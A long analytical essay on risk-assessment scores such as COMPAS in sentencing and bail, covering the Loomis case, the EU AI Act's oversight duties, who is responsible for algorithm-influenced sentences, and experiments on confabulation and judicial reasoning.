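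OQ's case ended in Wiesbaden in late 2025, seven years after her complaint. Her score was 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. The court found that SCHUFA had still not explained the score properly. IHK Saarland reports that the court required SCHUFA to explain the procedure it had applied to her in particular, and told the commissioner to take action against the company.

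The same duty in Wisconsin would have required the developer to tell Loomis how his twelve arrests, his age and his returns to custody each affected his score. His lawyer could then have shown Horne how much of the score repeated the record, and Horne could have decided whether the score added anything. The explanation would not have settled how long the sentence should be, so the developer would have been responsible for the score and Horne for how he used it.

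### The AI Act and human oversight

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of some AI systems to equip the people who use them. It classifies as high-risk any AI system intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. Under the preamble, such tools may support judges, but a human must make the final decision.

The maker of a high-risk system must give users enough information to interpret its output. It must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. The Act also lets anyone significantly affected by a decision based on the system's output ask that organisation to explain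 the system's role in it. Abrahamson wanted judges in Wisconsin to give a similar explanation.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act to delay them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which would include most tools for judges, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

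The Act may also not cover some of the tools that courts use. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and a worksheet with a few weighted facts is close to such software. Yet a worksheet can affect a sentence as much as a sophisticated program. The requirement to make overseers aware of a tool's limits is also weaker than it sounds, since the Loomis warnings did not change bail decisions in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment.

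### Who decided what counts as high risk

The developer of COMPAS chose to label scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and a judge who repeats the label "high risk" adopts those cut-offs. Each score covers a tenth of a reference group, so about three in ten members of that group will score "high" however many of them reoffend. The label mainly gives a person's rank relative to that group, though to a judge it sounds like a statement about how dangerous the person is.

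ProPublica's Florida records give an idea of what a cut-off costs. Take 1,440 people from them, of whom 514 reoffended within two years. Suppose that a court had detained everyone at or above a certain score:

| Cut-off | Detained, but did not reoffend | Released, but reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 577 | 73 |
| 7 | 239 | 275 |

Lowering the cut-off from 7 to 4 would have kept 202 more future reoffenders in jail, along with 338 more people who did not reoffend. That is about 1.7 needless detentions for each additional reoffender detained. Someone has to decide whether this is acceptable, which means weighing harms such as a burglary against harms such as a detained person losing their job.

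Choosing the most accurate cut-off still involves that decision, because it treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. In these records, a cut-off of 9 produced the fewest mistakes overall. A new model designed only to minimise mistakes would have released 82% of the people who did not reoffend and detained only 39% of those who did, which many legislators would think far too lenient.

In its manual, the developer leaves users to decide which level of risk is a problem. That is a fair defence when users have a table like the one above, but Horne had a bar chart instead. A company that supplies the labels without the error rates is responsible for the impression they give, even though it has no say in the sentence. It also cannot rely for long on having designed the tool for another purpose, because by the time of Zilly's appeal the tool's creator plainly knew that courts were using it for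 sentencing.

Wisconsin's corrections department included the score in Loomis's presentence report, with a warning against using it to decide whether to imprison him. The warning counts in the department's favour, but the department should have to explain why it supplied the score before anyone had completed a study of the tool on Wisconsin's population. The officer who entered the answers is responsible for their accuracy, but that is a smaller responsibility unless an answer is wrong.

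A legislature that requires judges to use a score, or recommends what they should do with it, takes on more responsibility than a private developer does. Kentucky's legislators accepted some additional risk to the public when they recommended release without money bail for most defendants. They had the authority to make that choice, which a developer lacks, and voters could hold them accountable for it. But they could not answer for any one defendant's release, because they knew nothing about that person. The judge had information about the defendant and could override the recommendation.

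Each contributor is therefore responsible for something different, not for a share of one responsibility. If Loomis asks, the developer should explain why an 8 counts as high, and the department should explain why Wisconsin trusted the tool. Only the judge can properly explain why Loomis got six years, which is probably the question he cares about most.

### Whether a score can take the blame

A score can help cause a prison term without being to blame for it. On the usual view, to blame someone is to demand that they recognise they acted wrongly and explain themselves, and perhaps that they apologise or do better. A score cannot consider such a demand. If COMPAS consistently overstated the risk for young defendants, the developer could correct the weights, but this would not punish COMPAS.

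Some philosophers think that a machine could itself be accountable, or even responsible, for what it does. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that a program can be a moral agent without having a mind. It must interact with its surroundings, be able to change its state without an outside prompt, and be able to change the rules by which it operates. They thought people could hold such a program accountable by modifying or deleting it, without calling it responsible in the full human sense. Christian List goes further in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He compares AI systems with corporations, which the law already treats as responsible although they have no feelings, and thinks a sufficiently capable system could be responsible too. It would have to be able to make judgements about right and wrong and control its actions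 accordingly.

The comparison with corporations is a reasonable challenge to the view that only creatures with feelings can be responsible, but it does not help a judge who wants to blame a risk score. COMPAS fails both tests because a fixed formula cannot change its own rules or form a view about whether a sentence is just. A future system that could argue about sentencing might pass List's test, but the judge would still have to answer for following it, as judges do now when they follow a prosecutor's bad argument.

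Ordinary people are more willing than philosophers to blame a machine. Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha tested this in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), in two experiments with 200 people each. Participants read about bail decisions in which a person or an AI system was either the decision-maker or an adviser. They blamed the AI system about as much as a person in the same role, and saw it as equally a cause of the outcome. But they assigned more of the continuing duties, such as overseeing the task, to people. They expected both people and AI systems to justify their decisions.

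*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), a later paper by the same researchers, gives reason to doubt that people who blame machines are judging wrongdoing. In three studies with 1,153 people in total, participants blamed designers and users more when they thought a system had been unfair or harmful. Perceived unfairness and harm had little or no effect on how much they blamed the system itself, which depended mainly on whether they thought it was appropriate to blame a machine at all. Whether the system could explain itself made no difference to how much they blamed anyone.

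These findings suggest a practical risk, but they do not settle who is responsible, since many people can be wrong about that. In Liu and Li's experiment, participants held a human reviewer less responsible when an AI system had done more of the work. If people also partly blame the system, which cannot answer them, a court or company may avoid questions it ought to face.

### Condemning a crime on the community's behalf

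If a tool could choose sentences as well as a good judge does, most of the objections so far would lose much of their force, because they concern secrecy, error and the difference between risk and desert. *Justice by Algorithm*, a philosophical paper on AI in sentencing, argues that something would still be missing. It compares two imaginary judges. Judge Judy considers each case herself, while Judge Joe always imposes the sentence recommended by a program that chooses sentences exactly as well as Judy does.

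The argument starts from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's claim that punishment expresses condemnation, which is why a prison sentence carries a stigma that a parking fine does not. By condemning a crime through its courts, a community shows the victim that it takes their rights seriously. A sentence also indicates how wrong the crime was, since a judge who gives one robber four years and another eight implies that the second did something worse. Joe implies no such thing with his sentences, because he has never considered which robbery was worse. The paper concludes that his sentences do not express condemnation, even when they are the right length.

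Someone other than the judge could condemn the criminal. If officials designed the program to punish some crimes more heavily because the community regards them as worse, the sentences might express that view. But a private citizen, or a software company acting on its own account, cannot condemn a criminal in everyone's name. The paper therefore proposes "meaningful public control", under which people with standing to act for the political community must remain morally responsible for every sentence. A private developer could still write the program if public bodies controlled its work closely enough.

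One objection is that judges sometimes have no choice of sentence. When the law fixes life imprisonment for murder, a judge who imposes it has not weighed the gravity of this murder against others, yet the sentence surely condemns. This is consistent with the paper's argument, because the legislature chose the penalty and has the standing to do so. The paper's claim that Joe is answerable for his policy of following the program but not for each sentence is weaker, because his office requires him to have reasons for each one. The defendant can properly ask him for those reasons, and should complain that he has none.

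A different objection is that the state may lack the standing to condemn anyone. Tommie Shelby has argued that a government complicit in the crimes it punishes, or guilty of similar wrongs, should contain violent crime without claiming moral superiority. If so, leaving sentences to a company's software might seem to do little harm. *Justice by Algorithm* replies that keeping public officials in charge at least makes the state's hypocrisy easier to see.

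The argument applies differently to COMPAS than to Joe's program, because COMPAS predicts reoffending and does not measure how bad a crime was. Even if elected officials had designed every part of it, a high score would not be a condemnation of anything. Horne condemned Loomis's conduct in his own words, as a public official, when he said that stray bullets could have killed bystanders. If the score also added a year, that year did not reflect a view of the shooting, but anyone who heard the sentence would have taken all six years as a measure of how serious the court thought the crime was.

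## Experiments on whether people know why they decided

Even if the score added a year to Loomis's sentence, Horne was not necessarily lying when he said it added nothing. Psychologists have run experiments in which people were sincerely but demonstrably wrong about why they chose something. The experiments on judges are fewer and harder to interpret.

### Swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked 120 people to choose the more attractive face from pairs of photographs of women. In some rounds, the experimenter then handed people the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected instead.

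People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including the swaps they identified in an interview afterwards, they noticed no more than 26%. The similarity of the two faces made no difference. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more swaps but still missed most of them.

Most people then explained a choice they had not made. In the clearest cases, they cited a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. A few explanations still fitted the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had liked her smile. Independent raters found explanations of swapped choices just as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real ones. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness". When they described such a trick to the participants who had missed every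 swap, 84% said they would have noticed it.

The same laboratory later tried the trick on opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave people a survey on moral questions, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements. When asked to explain their answers, 69% of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original answers. In a 2013 study during a Swedish election campaign, the researchers altered voters' answers to a political survey, and the voters noticed no more than 22% of the changes.

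The experiments show that people can give a detailed, confident explanation that is false without sensing that anything is wrong. Horne's certainty in 2015 is therefore weak evidence that he was right. Sentencing differs from the experiments because nobody swaps a judge's sentence, and Horne would have noticed if the transcript had recorded two years instead of six. The experiments also do not show how often people invent reasons for choices they really did make.

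### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, is the classic argument that people often do not know why they decided. In one of their experiments, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked directly.

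Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain a choice by considering what would usually lead someone to make it, rather than by observing what produced it. Shoppers might say they chose a pair of stockings for its quality, for example, because that is the usual reason for choosing stockings. As evidence, Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that participants' explanations in several experiments closely matched the guesses of outsiders who had only read descriptions of the situations. On this view, people are often right about their reasons, but only because the usual explanation happens to be true.

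If this is correct, a judge's explanation can sound convincing without being based on any special knowledge. Any Wisconsin lawyer who had read Loomis's file could have guessed that a judge would cite the shooting, the record and the failed periods of supervision. Horne's explanation would be the same whether he remembered weighing these things or inferred that he must have done so.

### Criticisms of Nisbett and Wilson

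The article did not settle the matter. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call it perhaps the most cited article in recent consciousness studies, but say that no research programme was continuing its work by then.

One criticism is that the shoppers may have been right about why they chose. Ben Newell and David Shanks, in a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences, suggest that people examined the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the best so far. This would favour the pair on the right, although no shopper treated its position as a reason. Position would then have affected the choice only through the order of the comparisons, and a shopper who said "I chose the one that seemed best" would have described the process fairly well.

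Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that researchers in many of the experiments had asked participants for something they could not have known. The researchers found an influence by comparing groups that saw different versions, but each participant saw only one. People may know what they considered without knowing how they would have behaved in the other group.

This defends self-knowledge in general, but it doesn't help Horne much, because his assurance was about what he would have done at a hearing that never took place. He was in a much better position to know that he had thought about the stray bullets.

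K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they are thinking or immediately afterwards. Reports become less reliable when people reconstruct their thoughts later or are asked for causes. By this standard, Horne's remarks while passing sentence are better evidence than his assurance seventeen months later, though those remarks too were partly a public justification.

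Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), but for some choices a trained interviewer helped participants recall, step by step, how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected the swap in 80% of cases. Careful questioning can therefore recover much that people would otherwise miss. But it may not recover their reasons, because someone can detect a swap just by remembering which face they picked.

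More recent work also gives a more favorable picture of self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Adam Morris and colleagues studied choices between options that differ in several ways. They compared the weight people said they gave each feature with the weight their choices implied, and found that people were often fairly accurate. Sentencing is more like this than like choosing between identical stockings, because the cases a judge compares really do differ. But a participant who makes many choices in a row, with the features in front of them, has a better chance to learn what matters to them than a judge explaining a single sentencing decision.

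### The regretful general and the hateful one

The most direct test for judges is to change a fact that should not matter, see whether their decisions change, and then read their reasons. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied ammunition, fuel and officers' salaries to an armed group in Bosnia, knowing that it was killing civilians. The legal question was whether this was enough for aiding and abetting, or whether the help also had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes.

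The researchers randomly varied whether an earlier decision of the tribunal weakly supported the defence or the prosecution, and which general the judges read about. Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who expressed deep regret and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission. Others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who told the trial court that his only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. A general's character may affect his sentence, but it is irrelevant to what aiding and abetting means.

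The study's online appendix lists the decisions of all 32 judges. Of the 15 who had Vuković's case, 13 upheld the conviction, compared with 7 of the 17 who had Horvat's. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted it would matter more than the defendant.

The judges' written reasons were almost entirely about law, policy and the evidence. One judge who upheld Horvat's conviction mentioned his remorse, but only to say that it came too late. None wrote that Vuković was hateful or that Horvat seemed a decent man.

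The precedents allowed either result. Several judges upheld Vuković's conviction although the precedent seemed to help him. They said that the defence had taken its wording out of context, or that the wording was a side remark and not binding. Some judges acquitted Horvat although the precedent was against him, and one of them decided that the question was still open. These are respectable legal arguments, and someone who read only one opinion would have no reason to suspect that the general's character had mattered.

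### How strong the evidence about judges is

The size of the effect is doubtful. Three of the 32 judges apparently entered the opposite of the decision they meant, since their reasons support the other side. Correcting those entries reduces the gap from about 45 percentage points to 40. Also excluding the two judges who wrote nothing and the one who wrote only that there was too little time reduces it to 33 points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve.

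Later experiments found weaker evidence that sympathy affects judges' decisions. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, extended the study to 299 judges in seven countries, including the American ones. The unsympathetic general still did worse, but only by nine points, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions.

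Judges may also resist some irrelevant influences better than other people. In *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested 253 judges and 800 members of the public, who were similarly divided over issues such as climate change and marijuana. Cultural outlook affected how the public interpreted statutes, but not how the judges did. Legal training does not necessarily make people follow the law more closely, though. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2023) gave the war crimes case to 91 students at elite US law schools. The precedent affected the students' decisions, but the defendant's character did not.

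As with the Kentucky bail recommendation, even a real effect on a group does not show which judges were affected. Those judges were also not necessarily confabulating, since some may have known that they disliked Vuković and kept quiet about it. Spamann and colleagues point out that judges must project a certain image to keep their legitimacy, which gives them a reason to write a legal opinion whatever led to the decision. Experiments that compare decisions with written reasons can show that the reasons are incomplete, but not whether the judge knew it.

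### How reasons can hide a bias or reduce it

John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li's *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (2019) reports experiments in which facts outside the law influenced the decisions of serving Chinese judges. The judges justified these decisions with ordinary legal techniques. They read flexible standards broadly or narrowly, argued that a rule did or did not apply, found or denied causation or foreseeability, and drew different conclusions from the same facts.

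Judges who reason honestly also make all of these moves, so a reader cannot infer bias from finding them in an opinion. A risk score could likewise make an old conviction seem "serious" to a judge who would otherwise have called it "dated".

Reasons may still affect decisions if judges have to write them before deciding. In Liu (2018), *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Chinese judges read material designed to arouse negative feelings about a defendant. Those who had to write their reasons first were significantly less affected by it than those who decided straight away. Making judges pause to deliberate had a similar effect, so part of the benefit may come from the extra time rather than the writing. Delegating the writing to someone else reinforced the bias.

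Katz and Zamir (2025) ran four experiments on a different effect of giving reasons, using cases where the formal rule led to a seemingly unfair result. Having to justify a decision in writing made people follow the rule more closely. This does not necessarily make the decision better, since fairness may be a good reason to depart from a rule, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that reasons are only added after a decision and do not affect it.

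Horne gave his reasons aloud as he passed sentence. Working them out may have protected Loomis a little from the score's influence if Horne did so before settling on six years, but it would have helped much less if he had already chosen the sentence.

### A few factors that predict most decisions

Other research compares what judges say they weigh with what best predicts their decisions. In 1975, Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konečni published an early study of bail in San Diego. Judges there who set bail in made-up written cases gave the most weight to the defendant's ties to the area, as the official criteria encouraged. In the real hearings that the researchers observed, the best predictor of bail was the amount the prosecutor asked for, and local ties had little direct effect.

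Mandeep Dhami observed bail hearings in two London courts for *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003). English magistrates tend to describe bail decisions as carefully balancing all the information. But a simple rule, which Dhami called passing the buck, predicted their decisions better than a model that weighed many factors. The rule was to check, one at a time, whether the prosecution, an earlier court or the police had already taken a strict line, and to predict a strict decision as soon as one had.

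Barton Beebe looked for the same pattern in written opinions. American courts decide whether one trademark infringes another by going through a list of factors, often eight or more. In his 2006 study of 331 federal opinions, Beebe found that a few factors, above all the similarity of the two marks, largely determined who won. Judges tended to find that the remaining factors favored the winner too. Beebe thought that judges often reached a result on the main factors and then made their findings on the others fit it.

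Horne also mentioned points in Loomis's favour, such as praise from Loomis's partner for him as a father. This suggests that Horne had not simply adjusted everything to fit the sentence.

The most detailed recent study, *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026), analysed 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The magistrates chose between a personal bond, which lets a defendant go without paying in advance, and a bond secured by money. The researchers tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about facts such as the defendant's age, earlier warrants and pending charges. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree at most five questions deep matched at least 85% of the decisions.

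That figure overstates the trees' accuracy, because the researchers first removed the roughly 18% of cases that none of their good models could predict. For one magistrate, Judge 4, the best tree was right 66% of the time before the removal, while a tree fitted to the remaining cases was right 92% of the time. The second tree did about equally well on both kinds of bond, so it was not just predicting the more common decision. But a test of whether a formula describes how someone decides should include the cases where the formula fails.

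The researchers removed these cases because they had read the files of 100 of them and attributed every one to a mistake in the records or missing information. One defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, which the magistrate wrote on the form but the database did not show. In two family assault cases that looked alike in the data, the magistrate treated the more violent one more strictly. The stated reasons were useful here because they explained decisions that the formula could not.

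### Why a good prediction does not reveal the reasoning

A magistrate whose decisions fit a decision tree of five questions may not be asking only those five questions. Manchanda and colleagues found between seven and 1,188 trees for each magistrate that fitted the decisions about equally well. Such trees can use quite different facts, so a magistrate cannot have been following all of them.

Different rules fit the decisions equally well because the facts in criminal cases are often correlated. Suppose that a prosecutor opposes release for nearly everyone who has missed court twice and for hardly anyone else, with six exceptions in every 100 cases. A magistrate who ignores the prosecutor and decides only by checking each record for two missed court dates will still agree with the prosecutor in 94 cases. A researcher could predict this magistrate's decisions accurately from the prosecutor's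 requests and wrongly conclude that the magistrate was following the prosecutor instead of judging each case. The San Diego and London findings are open to the same doubt, because prosecutors and police had often looked at the same facts as the court.

The model and the judge also have different information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi express this with two functions, one for a statistical tool's prediction and one for a judge's:

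tool's prediction = f(X)

judge's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

Here X stands for the recorded facts, U for relevant facts that only the judge sees, such as a gang tattoo, and ε for noise, such as the judge's tiredness. A researcher who models a judge's decisions from court records has only X. If people with long criminal records also tend to behave badly in court, the model will attribute some of the behaviour's influence to the criminal record. It may therefore predict the decisions very well and still be wrong about what the judge noticed.

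A judge can also truthfully say "I considered everything" when only a few of those things usually affect the decision. A buyer who has always chosen the cheapest three-bedroom house may still have read the survey, checked the schools and visited twice, and a collapsing roof would have changed the choice. Similarly, a magistrate may consider ten facts in every case when only two of them vary enough to change the result.

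Given these doubts, it would be unfair to conclude that a factor influenced a judge, but it is also hard to rule out. For 12 of the 21 Harris County magistrates, whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 most useful facts for predicting their decisions. This may reflect bias, which a magistrate might be unaware of, or differences between cases that the database did not record. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need an experiment like the one Spamann and Klöhn ran with their two generals.

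## If the judge's reasons were invented after the fact

Nobody can repeat the Loomis sentencing with a lower score, so no experiment will settle what led Horne to his decision. Rubel and colleagues mention in passing that he may have been confabulating, which would mean he sincerely believed that his own reasons had led to a result that COMPAS had produced. If so, his explanation hid the score's part in the decision, whereas people who launder their agency use a tool to hide their own part.

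### Hiding the score instead of the judge

The five conditions for agency laundering mostly support this contrast. The first three fit Horne whether or not he was confabulating. But the fourth requires people to obscure how far they caused the outcome themselves. A confabulating judge overstates her own role, because she presents the whole sentence as her own judgement, including the part that came from the risk score. Read literally, then, the definition of agency laundering doesn't cover her.

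A judge who invents her reasons afterward still fails to give an adequate account of the sentence she imposed. Rubel and colleagues think an account should state a person's actual reasons and intentions, and invented reasons don't do that, even if the judge sincerely believes them. The definition excludes her only because her failure has a different source.

The score can affect the sentence only through the judge, so reasons that hide its influence also hide that she gave way to it. But she caused the whole sentence whether or not she gave way. She is wrong only about how she caused it, and it seems clearer to call this a separate fault.

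Rubel and colleagues do not pursue the possibility that the judge's reasons were invented after the fact. They clear the Loomis sentence because Wisconsin requires independent supporting factors, but that requirement does not help here, since a judge who invents reasons afterward also supplies such factors.

### One sentence with four histories

Suppose a judge sentences a man named Reed to four years in prison for burgling a house while a family slept upstairs. The law allows anything from probation to ten years. In her written reasons, she cites the fear he caused and his two failures on probation, and adds that his risk score of nine out of ten is consistent with her view of him.

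The judge could have arrived at the same four-year sentence and the same page of reasons in four ways. Her stated reasons may have led her to it. The score may have led her to give four years instead of three without her noticing. Both may have influenced her, each strong enough to lead to four years alone. Or she may have known that the score decided the sentence and lied about it.

The table shows what would have happened in each case if the stated grounds had been weaker or the score had been low, with everything else the same. (In practice a better record would usually lower the score as well.)

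| What produced the four years | Weaker stated grounds, same score | Same stated grounds, low score | "It would have been the same without the score" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated reasons | Shorter sentence | Four years | True |
| The score, unnoticed | Four years | Shorter sentence | Sincere but false |
| Both, and either was enough | Four years | Four years | True |
| The score, knowingly | Four years | Shorter sentence | A lie |

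If the stated reasons produced the sentence, the score did not cause any of it. The judge deserves blame if four years was too harsh and credit if it was fair. She can answer for it truthfully, and Reed knows which reasons to challenge. If he shows that he missed his probation appointments because he was in hospital, he should get a shorter sentence.

The confabulating judge added the extra year because she deferred to the risk score. She has not tried to deceive Reed, so he cannot accuse her of dishonesty, though he may be able to accuse her of carelessness. She is still answerable for the whole sentence because it was her job to decide it, but her explanation for the extra year will be wrong.

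Checking the judge's facts won't show that she invented her reasons afterward, because the facts may be correct. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti 2017), a philosophical paper on everyday confabulation, describes an imaginary shopper who picks a nightgown because it is on the right but says she chose it because it was softer, and it really is softer. Reed's failures on probation are also real, so his lawyer may spend the whole hearing on hospital records and never challenge the score, which includes three arrests that belong to Reed's brother. Even if the lawyer wins the point about the hospital, four years will still feel right to the judge, and she will decide that the family's fear is enough to justify it.

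Loomis may have been in a stranger position, because he did attack the score. If Horne was confabulating, Loomis was right that the score had affected his sentence, and the judge sincerely told him that it had not.

If the judge's stated reasons and the risk score were each enough to lead her to the sentence, her explanation is true but incomplete. She is as responsible as she would have been without the score, because her reasons contributed to the sentence and would have been enough on their own. But Reed has to defeat both grounds to get a shorter sentence, and he has been told about only one.

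The lying judge is the most to blame, since she has deceived Reed about why he is in prison. But he has a better chance of uncovering her real reasons than the confabulating judge's, because she knows them and could reveal them in an early draft, a message to a clerk or her answer to an awkward question. The duty to give reasons may also deter her from lying, because she would have to break it knowingly. The confabulating judge has no lie to confess and believes she is doing her duty.

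### The reason for which a judge acts

All four judges have the same good reasons for giving Reed four years, but those reasons do not explain the sentence in every case. Donald Davidson made this distinction in a 1963 article that became a starting point for modern philosophy of action. He thought that a reason for acting consists of a wish and a belief (Speaks 2004, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*). A judge might wish to protect families from burglars and believe that a four-year sentence would do so. But someone can have a reason for an action, and perform it, without acting for that reason. Davidson concluded that the reason for which a person acts must be a cause of the action. His main argument was that nothing else seems able to explain the "because" in "she did it because he had failed on probation".

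If Davidson is right, a judge who explains her sentence in this way is making a claim about what caused her to impose it, and that claim can be false even if the defendant's record is as bad as she says.

The judge's view of the record could also help cause the sentence without being her reason for it. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight and knows that he could let go. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the man falls. His wish and his belief caused the fall, but he did not drop the man intentionally. Similarly, Reed's failures on probation might worry the judge enough that she turns to the assessment, and its score of nine then determines the sentence. Her belief about his record is one of the causes, but she did not choose four years for that reason. This indirect influence is easy to miss with COMPAS, because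 its scores rest largely on the record that the judge believes she weighed for herself.

Davidson accepted that people can be wrong about their own reasons, but he thought they only occasionally have to accept evidence of it. That may be partly because others rarely have such evidence to show them. The people in the photograph experiments had no cause to doubt their explanations until the researchers revealed the swap.

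People can also act for a reason without being aware of it. An entry on reasons for action in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Michael Smith's example of a vain man who goes to a particular shop because it has a mirror, though he never consciously thinks of this. Being unaware of his reason hardly makes him less vain. The same could be true of Reed's judge. If she came to believe Reed was dangerous because of the nine and then forgot why she believed it, she used the score as evidence. She acted on a reason, and her mistake is much like that of any judge who trusts a witness too much. If the nine merely made four years feel normal to her, it was a cause but not a reason, and it is harder to blame her for the extra year. In either case, explaining the sentence by Reed's record alone would count as confabulation.

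### A backup that played no part

Horne's assurance in 2015 was about what his other reasons would have led him to do. It is weak evidence of what did move him, as imaginary cases in Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) help to show. A man called Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones might be so frightened that he forgets his own decision and thinks only of the threat. Frankfurt says that Jones is then hardly responsible for what he does, although he would have done it anyway. Alternatively, Jones might act on his original reasons, even though the threat would have moved him if he had not had them. He is then fully responsible, because the threat did not influence him.

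In Frankfurt's most famous example, Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to force him, but Jones does it for his own reasons and Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he is as responsible as he would have been without Black there.

Suppose a score would have raised the sentence if the judge had been inclined to leniency, but it in fact had no effect. The score is then like Black and gives her no excuse. The same reasoning counts against Horne's assurance, because the frightened Jones, like Kaiserman's hypnotised bystander, had good reasons that would have been enough but did not act on them.

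Frankfurt's conclusion that responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise remains controversial. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that people who find his stories persuasive have fallen for a bad argument. We do not need to settle this dispute to assess a sentencing judge's responsibility, because a risk score leaves the judge free to decide otherwise. But the distinction in Frankfurt's stories between what moved someone to act and what would have done so only if needed still applies to judges.

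Frankfurt admits that it would be very difficult to know which motive Jones acted on, or whether he acted on two that were each sufficient. His replacement principle, quoted in *Responsibility and Control* (Fischer 1982), excuses people who acted "only because" they could not have done otherwise. Because of the word "only", a judge whose own reasons also helped to produce the sentence would have no excuse under this principle, even if the score had been irresistible.

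Fischer illustrates the principle with two drug addicts who are both content to be addicts. One takes the drug because he thinks it would be useless to resist, the other because he likes it, without ever considering whether he could resist. On Frankfurt's theory, only the second man is responsible. A judge who thinks a risk score of nine leaves her no choice resembles the first man, but she is not excused as he is, because the law does leave her a choice and she ought to know it.

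What counts as "the same sentence" is also somewhat unclear. Peter van Inwagen suggested that an event with different causes would have been a different event. On that view, if the score helped to cause Loomis's sentence, a six-year sentence given without COMPAS would have been a different sentence of the same length. Fischer doubts the principle, since the attack on Pearl Harbor would surely have been the same attack if the emperor had ordered it in different words. The argument should probably not depend on whether the sentences are the same. A defendant cares how long his sentence is, and he also cares what caused it, because the causes determine what he should dispute.

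### Whether the judge would have departed from a bad score

Fischer and Mark Ravizza later developed an account of how people can control an action even if they have no alternative to it. As Rubel and colleagues summarise it, a person has "guidance control" over an action if the action has its source in that person, and if the person would act on strong reasons for or against it when they had access to those reasons. Applying this to Reed's judge means asking how the process that actually led to the four years would have responded to different reasons.

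She passes an easy version of the test. If Reed had lost the use of his legs since the burglary, she would surely have noticed and reduced the sentence. The score's influence was also not alien to her, because it worked through her own attention and memory, whereas in Fischer's version of the Black story a neurosurgeon implants a device in Jones's brain. She therefore controlled the sentence in general. Whether she controlled the extra year depends on whether she would have departed from a bad score.

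If Reed's lawyer showed before sentencing that the score included his brother's arrests, the judge would probably try to ignore the score. She might not succeed. The German lawyers and judges who threw dice had no reason to think the total meant anything, but it still affected the sentences they chose.

If the mistake comes to light a week after the sentence, Reed's prospects are worse. The judge believes the score made no difference, so she sees nothing to reconsider and refuses his request in good faith. Judges can correct a bad reason only if they know they relied on it. Horne knew what he had counted against Loomis when he amended his sentence in the prescription-drug case, and Babler knew what he had counted against Zilly when he reduced his.

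Even the most self-aware judge would miss some faults in a score. If the weights are secret and out of date, for example, Reed's file won't show it, and a failure to depart from the score is then little evidence about the judge's control. The confabulating judge is at a particular disadvantage once someone has discovered a fault. Another judge would then correct the sentence, but she thinks there is nothing to correct, so she had at most partial control over the extra year.

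### When a judge ought to have known

Partial control excuses the judge only if she did not cause the lack of control herself. Fischer and Ravizza trace responsibility back to earlier choices, as with Hart's drunken captain. The judge's earlier choice might be not finding out how scores affect her. Rubel and colleagues, discussing Facebook's advertising system, point out that what people could reasonably have found out matters as well as what they knew.

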